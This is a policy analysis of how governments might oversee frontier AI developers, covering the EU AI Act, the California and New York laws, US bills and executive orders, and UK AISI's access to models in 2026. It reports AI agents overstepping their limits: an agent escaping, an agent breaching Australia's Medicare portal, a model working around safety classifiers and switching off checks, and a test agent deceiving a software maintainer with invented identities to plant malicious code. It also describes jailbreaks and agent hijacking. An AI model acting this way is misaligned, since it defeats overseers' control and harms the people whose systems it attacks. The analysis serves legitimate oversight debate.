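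Two American states have chosen lighter laws based on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state attorney general enforces the law, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

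New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws require companies to report certain events, so a company can't opt out. But neither law gives officials the right to test a model or hold back its release. Of the five functions of oversight, they strengthen and enforce the first but add little to the third. The fines are also small for these companies, since a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour.

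California's summaries on internal use give it oversight of activity inside AI laboratories in one respect that the EU may not have. The text of Illinois's AI safety law goes further by making development itself a trigger for regulation, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws still depend on deployment, according to Huxiu.

### Whether powers are empty without staff and political will

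Supporters of expert coordinating units reasonably reply that a legal right to examine a model is of little use if government staff cannot understand what they find, and that a fine deters nobody if politicians will not allow it. They would rather have a hundred good testers with no statute than a team too small to use the powers a statute gives it.

The EU's case gives this reply some support. The AI Office has only about 40 people working on AI safety. The November letter noted that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and it asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, Article 91 could leave officials with many documents that they have to take on trust.

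Politicians have also complained about the pace. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The New York Times reported in September that the president and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, because of what it might cost Europe if other countries did not follow (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Stepping up regulation also risks American retaliation. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate.

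Still, the Commission did announce that fine, knowing how he was likely to react. Four months is also a short time for a regulator that has to give companies a hearing before it punishes them. Officials could have started slowly because they lacked the will to act, or because they want their first case to survive in court.

The reply also shows only that legal powers are not sufficient for oversight. They may still be necessary, as the argument from compulsion holds. More staff would have helped the AI Office judge the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, but would not have obliged either company to send better ones. Political will is no easier to find under a voluntary system, since a government afraid to use an existing law will not convincingly threaten to pass a new one.

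The Commission's next steps will provide better evidence on both objections than its first four months have. An evaluation under Article 92 would show whether its staff and outside experts can test a frontier model well enough to contradict the developer. An order to change or withdraw a leading American model would test the Commission's will much more than a request for documents would.

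## The view that a small unit can oversee if it is given a few specific powers

The third view is that a unit can stay small and command nobody if it has one or two hard powers, meaning rights that ministers or developers cannot simply ignore. The European Commission has five powers over developers but in four months has publicly used only the mildest, so an overseer may not need many powers if it has the right ones. This view appears mostly piecemeal, in bills and policy papers that would add a particular power to an existing unit.

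### Six powers and what each would fix

The most obvious power to give a small unit is a statutory right of access to models. In the hospital example, the developer would have to hand over its model even if its managers preferred not to. A well-drafted law would also set terms that developers now decide themselves, such as how many weeks testers get and whether they receive a version with the safeguards off. The American AI Security Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in September 2026, would create such a right, though for the National Security Agency (NSA) rather than a small unit. Developers would have to give the NSA full access to the most powerful models before release so that it could test whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). A right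 of access does not oblige the developer to fix the problems that testers find.

Mandatory incident reports would cover what testing misses, including accidents inside the company before testers arrive. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would require all frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the director of the US centre, now CAISSI. A later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts four kinds of event as critical: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The definition matters because the developer is the first to decide whether an event counts. The unusual communications that OpenAI's team noticed in May 2026 might not have met this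 definition until the agent escaped in July.

A finding achieves little if its recipient can ignore it, so legislators could require ministers or developers to respond within a fixed time, either accepting the finding or explaining publicly why they reject it. For ministers, this would help with the fifth function of oversight, because a health minister who left hospital computers unrepaired would have to defend the decision in a signed, published letter. But a developer could still publish a weak excuse and release the model. The duty also gives ministers no new power to act, so a British minister who agreed that a release should wait would have no legal means of delaying it.

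Clearance power is the right to review a decision and hold it back before it takes effect. The White House's regulatory review office, OIRA, has this power over other agencies' draft rules. An AI unit could have it over departments' purchases of frontier AI or, more ambitiously, over developers' releases. A release would then have to wait until officials finished their review, whereas under the EU AI Act it goes ahead unless they intervene in time. Clearance is the only one of the six powers that would reliably stop the hospital model. It is also the riskiest to give a small team, because a backlog could hold up harmless products for months. Letting releases go ahead automatically after a deadline would limit these delays.

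A protected budget would help the unit's staff speak frankly, though it would not affect developers directly. A unit that asks a minister for money every year has a reason not to embarrass that minister. A legislature could fix the budget for several years or fund the unit through a levy on developers. A more ambitious version would give the unit some influence over other departments' budgets. The US drug policy office has this influence through budget certification, the right to judge whether departments' funding requests are adequate.

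Finally, a duty to publish would counter the temptation to soften findings, because staff could tell an angry developer that the law left them no choice. It would also reveal which companies had refused testing, so customers could take that into account. The American framework for voluntary testing shows how little outsiders may know without such a duty. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

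The unit would need to withhold some details at first, since a full account of how a model breaks into hospital software would help attackers. It could immediately publish which model it tested, for how long, and whether the developer fixed the problems, then release the technical details once hospitals had repaired their software.

### The House bill to put the American centre into law

A commerce secretary created CAISSI, so a later one could presumably close it. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would establish it in statute and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) reports that members introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 and that the House Science Committee advanced it a week later. The committee recorded a vote of 29–0.

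The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have the centre measure the risks of AI systems to national and economic security, evaluate American and foreign models, and help write voluntary standards. The committee then added work on standards for AI agents and on AI that does AI research by itself.

The director would also be guaranteed a place in any White House process on AI policy, and could send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. This would help the centre inside government. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, the centre had no role in the June 2026 executive order on testing frontier models, although testing them is its main job.

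On the six powers, the bill offers much less:

| Power | What H.R. 9363 provides |
|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements only |
| Incident reports | None (a companion bill, H.R. 9333, would create a voluntary scheme for reporting flaws) |
| Duty to accept a finding or explain | None |
| Clearance power | None, and the text denies the director any regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority |
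| Protected budget | Authority for $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which Congress would still have to appropriate |
| Duty to publish | None (the director may publish evaluations, but needs a company's consent to reveal information it supplied) |

Even the centre's legal existence would be temporary, because the section that creates it expires five years after enactment.

The committee's main dispute was about money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026. Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He also proposed lifting the bill's cap of 15 specialists on higher pay, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Babin, thought the centre should perhaps get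 even more than the amendments offered but did not want to endanger the bill, according to *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*. The centre evidently had supporters in both parties, but they still approved a figure that the bill's sponsor and the chairman considered too low.

None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that week that consensus in Congress was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, hoped the House would take up the bills before this Congress ends, according to the Office of Rep. Lofgren. It ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses.

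### Outside assessors for the White House's testing framework

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed changes to testing under Executive Order 14409, the June order that left CAISSI out. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, begins with the problem that the director of the NSA both sets the classified standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. If the agency makes a mistake, no outsider with the right expertise can catch it.

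Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work under long-term agreements with the government. The agreements restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They also have the necessary secure buildings and technical staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in the government's programme for approving cloud computing services. Liu accepts that another layer of assessment would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts.

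The other proposal concerns "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to new models, for example to protect critical infrastructure. Nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency.

These changes would improve assessment, the second function of oversight, and add a modest duty to publish, but they would not oblige a developer to submit a model. The research centres' independence from government is also less clear than their independence from developers, because they already work with the agencies whose judgements they would check. The Federation has been bolder elsewhere about what should follow voluntary schemes. Its *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns against a decade of voluntary commitments with "no enforceable accountability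 to show for it".

### A statutory basis for UK AISI

A statute can give a unit a secure legal existence and legal powers, but British proposals often fail to distinguish the two. The AI bill that ministers long promised was strongest on legal existence. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told technology companies that it would focus on large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT. According to eWeek, it would also have made the institute an "arm's length" body, which runs its daily affairs with some independence from ministers. This would have made it harder for a minister to pressure the testers or quietly abolish them, but would not by itself have made any developer hand over a model.

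Ministers' later answers to Parliament moved away from a bill and towards existing regulators. In September 2026 the government refused to support the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the MP Alex Sobel was about to present, but it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The campaign group ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit superintelligence and create powers to monitor and control AI development, which goes far beyond giving a testing unit a few specific powers.

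The public petition *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (Parallel Parliament, 2025) is the proposal closest to the middle view. It asked that the institute be given legal authority to evaluate models before their release in Britain, and that its teams work inside the sector regulators. Those teams are a sensible idea because they would put people who understand the models alongside regulators who already have powers. Few people noticed the petition, and an early estimate projected that it would close with 84 signatures.

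A narrow British law could be short. It might give the institute the right to test any frontier model before release in Britain, let a court fine a company that refused, and require a minister to answer serious findings in public. To cover the third function too, it would have to let someone, probably that minister, delay the release.

### Whether powers would destroy trust

UK AISI could lose some of its access to frontier companies if it gained the power to punish them, because their lawyers might start to filter everything the institute receives. Westminster Brief reports that in a May 2026 debate in Parliament, a minister praised the institute as one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies. In the United States, industry has already objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing duties in the draft Great American AI Act, according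 to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

H.R. 9363 addresses this worry by barring federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information a company gives the centre to regulate the related activity. That should make companies more candid, but it has a serious drawback. If a developer gave the centre test results showing that its model could attack hospitals, no regulator could rely on those results to demand a fix. The clause plainly covers information the company supplies, but it is less clear whether it covers what the centre's own testers discover.

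The best reply is that the six powers threaten trust to very different degrees, so legislators can choose among them. A protected budget does not threaten developers. Requiring every company to file incident reports may even make it easier for developers to be candid, because an honest developer would no longer look worse than a rival that keeps quiet. Testers can work by agreement and use a right of access only if a developer refuses. Legislators could also narrow the American promise so that officials could not fine a company for a danger it disclosed voluntarily but could still require the company to fix it.

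Clearance power and prompt publication are harder to reconcile with a friendly partnership, since both can cost a developer money just after it has cooperated. But a unit with a right of access needs less goodwill. It might lose some informal tips and still see every model. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much of what testers now learn comes from conversations that no statute could compel.

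### Whether the unit would become a small regulator

The other objection is that one power leads to the next. A right of access needs a penalty for refusal, which needs an enforcement procedure and a right of appeal. Incident reports need definitions that somebody has to keep updating. The small expert unit soon has a legal department and a rulebook, and the middle view becomes the view that oversight requires legal powers over developers.

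American legislation moved in this direction within weeks. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have had the centre license private auditors, who would get access to company materials and report back to it. The draft also offered the centre $300 million over three years, Cybersecurity Dive reported. On 23 July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed from the same framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). This bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license the auditors and write binding minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, with 180 days to write the requirements. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. An office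 with those rule-making powers is a regulator, even if it is small. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee.

Much of this objection is correct. A right of access, mandatory incident reports and clearance over releases are regulatory powers, because they compel companies. Anyone who wants them accepts the second view's main claim, that some public body must be able to compel developers.

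The best reply is that a unit with one narrow power, unlike a full regulator, doesn't have to write rules for a whole industry, license companies or check every promise they make, so it can spend most of its money on testers. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, defends the FRONTIER Act on related grounds, arguing that licensed assessors can adapt as technology changes while detailed standards in a statute cannot.

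Legislators can also leave the power to stop a release with another body. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to require licences for two Anthropic models after researchers found a way around their safeguards. According to Mills, Anthropic temporarily disabled both models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. CAISSI, which is part of the same department, needed no such power of its own. But this division only helps if the official who can stop a model listens to the people who test it, so the duty to answer a finding may matter as much as the right of access.

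## Whether access to models lasts without a legal right to it

Narayan's strongest argument against giving UK AISI legal powers has been that the institute already sees nearly every Western frontier model before release. In September 2026 it did not get to see one, and the White House asked two American developers to withhold their next models from it as well. Access resumed in October without any change in British law. How much this counts against voluntary access depends on who withheld the models and why.

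### What UK AISI's agreements give it

The institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team that Rishi Sunak's government set up to study the most capable models. Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government has since announced that the institute will move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The move looks incomplete, because in October 2026 the institute's website still described it as a directorate of the science department, although the Cabinet Office was already answering journalists' questions about it.

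None of these changes gave the institute power over developers, and as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, only legislation could do so. Its agreements with individual companies are often memoranda of understanding, which record what both sides intend to do but are not normally enforceable in court. Such agreements are easy to update and easy to let lapse. The US government uses them too, and in May 2026 it had just updated those it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

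While the arrangement works, testers get far more than customers do. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions the public never gets, and internal security information. The researchers also received early safeguards to attack and data from the classifiers, the programs that screen requests and block dangerous ones.

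Access beyond the public version matters most for tests of hacking ability. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards, only to vetted organisations. When Fable's classifiers flag a request as a possible cyberattack, an older model usually answers it instead. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable therefore performs about as well as the older model on hacking tasks. A tester with only the public version would mostly be measuring the older model's hacking ability.

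In one test, Anthropic measured how often models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's usual defences removed. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for its predecessor, Mythos 5.

Even testers with good access have little time and see only part of the evidence. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before release and could read the model's reasoning as it worked. It also received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks and written answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one Anthropic employee. To assess how far the model could automate AI research, METR relied mainly on this information from Anthropic, supplemented by a few tests of its own. It said it was not checking whether the model complied with Anthropic's own risk thresholds.

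UK AISI's terms may be better or worse than METR's, but no visiting team can gather some of the evidence itself. Anthropic based its judgment that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers mainly on its own staff's extensive daily use of the model, which nobody can repeat in two weeks. Anthropic also monitors how its models behave inside the company, and found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or switching off checks on its helper programs, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. An outside team would probably miss behavior this rare and would have to take the figure on trust.

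### September and October 2026

The US government had been increasing its control over new models all summer. After the June export controls on two Anthropic models, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

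President Trump had just signed an executive order that promised a "voluntary process" for sharing models with the government 30 days before wider release. OpenAI executives said no such process existed yet, as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported. By July the two companies needed government approval for the partners they gave early access to. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

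Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic released without submitting it to UK AISI beforehand. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported this on 9 September, citing the Financial Times. Anthropic said that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI had tested beforehand.

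On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

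The US official said the reason was that Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. That is a reasonable aim for an American official, but it puts Britain at a disadvantage. If a new model can break into hospital software, American hospitals get their repairs first, and British officials may not yet know that there is anything to repair. If a developer launches as soon as the American review ends, UK AISI gets the model at the same time as customers, too late to test it and have safeguards changed before launch.

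It is less clear which models the request affected. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treated these as the affected models and counted Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The evidence for a second refusal is thin. Mythos 5.1 is the only model that *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) named as withheld by Anthropic, and the only one that UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged not receiving. He said that the institute still had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers". Nobody has established that OpenAI held anything back, and the company declined to comment to Bloomberg.

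On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. UK AISI would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Narayan, according to Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. The White House and the two companies in the original story did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers still have no duty to share models with Britain, but if the Telegraph's account is right, they may do so without upsetting their own government.

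Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that Britain regained access after 17 days, but that figure is the time between the two newspaper reports. The disruption probably lasted longer, because Mythos 5.1 had been available to customers for 40 days by the time of the reversal. UK AISI had therefore lost the chance to test it before release.

### Anthropic's choice or American pressure

Butcher writes that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic launched the model more than three weeks before anyone reported a request, which makes this claim harder to accept. An earlier private request is quite possible, though. The US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", and Anthropic mentioned coordination with the government in its announcement.

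But the policy evidently did not stop every test. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release in the same week that it missed Mythos 5.1. It had also tested Mythos 5, even though the US government had restricted that model to selected American organisations. Ticong asks why Mythos 5.1 was different, and neither Anthropic nor the British government has publicly answered.

Anthropic may have had its own reasons to be slow to send out a stronger model, whether or not Washington asked it to. Weeks before the launch, UK AISI had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during its hacking tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and disabled Anthropic's safeguards against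 hacking, so the test did not resemble normal use. Anthropic accepted that both security controls and the model's behaviour had failed, and it paused some outside cybersecurity tests while it tightened containment.

The decision was not purely voluntary, though. In June the Commerce Department had shown that it could force Anthropic to withdraw two models, so a polite request from another part of the same government carried a good deal of weight. The shadow of hierarchy is supposed to make developers cooperate with testers, but here it probably made at least one of them less willing to cooperate with foreign testers. In terms of the earlier inequality, American displeasure added to the disadvantages of cooperating with Britain, and Britain had no comparable threat to offset this.

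### What a British access law could reach

The effect of a British right of access would depend on where the obstacle came from.

| Why the developer withholds a model | Example from 2026 | What a British right of access would do |
|---|---|---|
| It decides to | Possibly Mythos 5.1 | Oblige it to hand over the model or face a penalty |
| Washington asks it to | The September request | Give it a legal reason to decline, at some risk of annoying its own government |
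| Washington orders it to | The June export controls | Leave it unable to obey both governments |

A British law would help most when a company itself refused access, but only if Parliament chose the right trigger for the duty to provide it. A duty triggered by release in Britain would have missed Mythos 5.1, which went only to American organisations. But Fable 5.1, which shares its underlying model, was on general release, so a law covering that model in every configuration the developer offers anywhere could have reached Mythos 5.1 too. If the law had covered only the product on sale in Britain, testers would have received Fable 5.1, which passes hacking requests to an older model.

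If the White House only asked a developer to stop giving Britain access to a model, a British statute requiring access might help more than it first appears. The developer's lawyers could tell the White House that the company had to obey the law in a country where it does business, which is easier than saying that it preferred to please the British government. But the developer could also limit the model's release in Britain or hand over as little as the statute allowed. Its managers would have to decide which government could hurt the company more, which for an American company is usually the US government.

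British law couldn't overcome a binding American order that kept a model from UK AISI. Parliament could keep the untested model off the British market, but that wouldn't give UK AISI access or protect British hospitals from an attacker who used the model elsewhere. Only the US government can lift such an order, so Britain would need an agreement with Washington, for instance to let both countries test at the same time. Narayan's lobbying in October made some progress towards this. According to Butcher, Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also pledged to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards.

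Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should also depend less on early access. It could support British companies that test AI systems, help set the requirements they must meet, and do more research on verifying and tracing what AI agents do. Several countries, including the United States, already use its testing software. The institute can also test open models without permission, as it did when it measured how far they lag behind closed ones at hacking. All of this work is worth doing, and a foreign government could not easily stop it. But ministers wouldn't learn from it what an unreleased model can do, which they need to know to get a danger fixed before release.

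### The Australian Medicare breach

Access to models does not guarantee that a government will hear about accidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

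A testing agreement would probably not have helped. Testers examine a model for a week or two under conditions they choose, but this agent did its damage on somebody else's computers. The government needed prompt notice, and a delay of about three months kept it from checking for other damage or warning the operators of similar systems while the incident was fresh.

The case supports mandatory incident reports, but a law's effect would depend on when its deadline starts and how it defines an incident. Reporting deadlines often run from the moment a company discovers an incident, so if OpenAI was slow to notice the breach, a 72-hour deadline would have saved less time than it appears to. The breach was embarrassing but did little direct harm, so a law that covered only catastrophic risks might not have required a report.

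A legislature must also decide who has to report. In October the British government planned amendments to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the duty on operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. This will help when the victim notices the attack and recognises that an AI agent was responsible. A duty on developers would cover cases that only the developer knows about. The United States moved towards such a duty on 9 October, when Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

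Treating the Medicare case as typical of OpenAI would be unfair, because the company did report the Hugging Face attack to the EU AI Office. The difference may be that the AI Office could rely on the EU's AI Act, but Hugging Face, as a technology company, was also likely to notice an intruder and talk about it. Two incidents are too few to separate these explanations.

### What METR could and could not conclude

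In October 2026 METR published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had assessed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models might pursue aims nobody intended. It had rated the risk "very low" until August, when it raised the rating because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

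So a skilled outside evaluator could judge what the models were able to do, but could not establish that they were safe for any reason other than their weak capabilities. This is a serious limit, because that reason will no longer hold once models improve enough. A legal right of access might have given METR more documents and time, but it would not have provided a reliable method for detecting misalignment, which nobody has yet.

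Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A minister who read only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring.

The review is also evidence against the worry that testers who depend on a company's goodwill will soften what they publish. METR publicly criticised Anthropic even though it needs the company's permission to do this work. But Anthropic had invited the scrutiny and has a reputation for openness to protect. A developer with more to hide could choose not to invite METR, and readers would have no review to compare with the company's claims.

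### What this means for the three views

The events of the autumn weakened the case for relying on expertise and closeness to the head of government, but did not refute it. UK AISI's expertise did not protect its access, though a minister's influence helped restore it within weeks, when a bill would have taken many months. The White House's success also suggests that a small coordinating office can be effective. The National Cyber Director's office had no power to license AI models, yet OpenAI limited a release at its request in June, and Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 for the same reason. But that office is close to the president of the country where the developers are based, and that government had recently used export controls. Closeness to a British prime minister is less useful to a unit that needs American models. Narayan's own tone has also changed, and in October he was preparing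 to say that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves.

People who want legal powers can reasonably argue that UK AISI lost access partly because nobody was obliged to provide it. The Medicare delay is better evidence for them, because it involved no diplomatic dispute and a reporting duty directly addresses the problem. Their case is weaker where the developer's home government is the obstacle. The EU has a legal right to evaluate models but has not announced an evaluation, so nobody knows whether that right would still secure access after an American request to wait, let alone under an export ban.

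For anyone who wants to give a small unit a few specific powers, the events of the autumn suggest that mandatory incident reports are the best choice. They would have helped in Australia and would threaten testers' relations with developers very little. A right of access is worth having if it covers the underlying model, wherever and in whatever form the developer first releases it. Neither power would have overcome the June export controls, so a British unit with these powers would also need an understanding with Washington, which ministers would do better to negotiate before the next dispute begins.

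## Whether developers act on findings and requests that nobody can enforce

Access to a model is of little use unless the developer acts on what testers find. In the cases that developers and government testers have published, the developer usually did.

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and use other software for its user. Testers at the American centre CAISI found two security flaws in it. By combining them with an attack on the agent itself, the testers could control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Their attack worked about half the time. In September OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

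UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI changed its products and safeguards in response. In September 2025, Anthropic described a more extensive repair it made after government testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that method.

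UK AISI's work may have made models harder to misuse. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's testers needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than seven hours in the newer one. The developers' own staff and private testers also worked on the problem, so the improvement was not all due to the institute.

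### Releases that went ahead anyway

The same report said that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, which means developers kept selling models whose safeguards government experts could defeat.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), the document that describes the model's tests and risks, reports that UK AISI had found several jailbreaks, including one that got past every layer of protection. OpenAI released the model while still working on a patch. It argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many alarms and lost their account. The decision may have been sensible, but OpenAI made it alone, and UK AISI could not have forced a delay.

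In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for the safeguards meant to stop people from using GPT-5.5 for hacking. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but it gave the institute a wrongly configured version, so the testers could not check whether the final safeguards worked. Confirming that a developer has fixed a problem is half of the fourth function of oversight. A regulator could have made OpenAI supply a working version before launch.

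Developers outside the voluntary system have less reason to respond. In September 2025 the American centre reported on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. DeepSeek had already published the model's weights, so it could not have recalled every copy even if it had wanted to. The report was mainly useful as a warning to customers.

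### What a list of successes cannot show

The published cases don't show how often developers act on findings, because nobody has published the full list of findings. Suppose testers report 40 weaknesses, the developer fixes 25, and the two sides jointly describe the five best fixes. A reader would see only successes, although 15 weaknesses remain unfixed. British ministers' refusal to comment on testing makes it harder to learn about the unpublished findings.

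In these cases, developers also had good reasons to grant the requests. A flaw that lets strangers take over customers' accounts is bad for business, and many software companies pay outsiders to report such flaws. OpenAI would probably have fixed the problems in ChatGPT Agent no matter who found them. Government testers deserve credit for finding them first, but a quick repair is weak evidence that a developer would accept a request it disliked.

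A request to postpone a release would be a much better test, because the developer would lose sales and perhaps its lead over a rival. None of the cases above involved a postponement. They suggest that the developer in the hospital example would readily improve the safeguards, but they are little evidence of whether it would hold the model back for a month while hospitals repaired their software. American officials did ask developers to hold models back in 2026, so the United States offers better evidence of how developers respond to expensive requests.

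### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 sets out a voluntary arrangement. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials were to design a framework through which developers could:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model";
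- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The NSA's classified test for which models are covered measures hacking ability, so a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon could apparently fall outside the arrangement.

The order's section on the framework does not say what should happen if officials find something dangerous. It does not require the developer to fix the problem, delay the release or even reply. It also says that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The order offers the government information and a chance to assess it, but leaves the third and fourth of the five functions to the developer's goodwill.

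The order also preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws. Its promise not to create a licence therefore did not prevent the Commerce Department from imposing export controls on two Anthropic models later that month. A developer reading the whole order could see that the process was voluntary and that the government would keep its other means of pressure.

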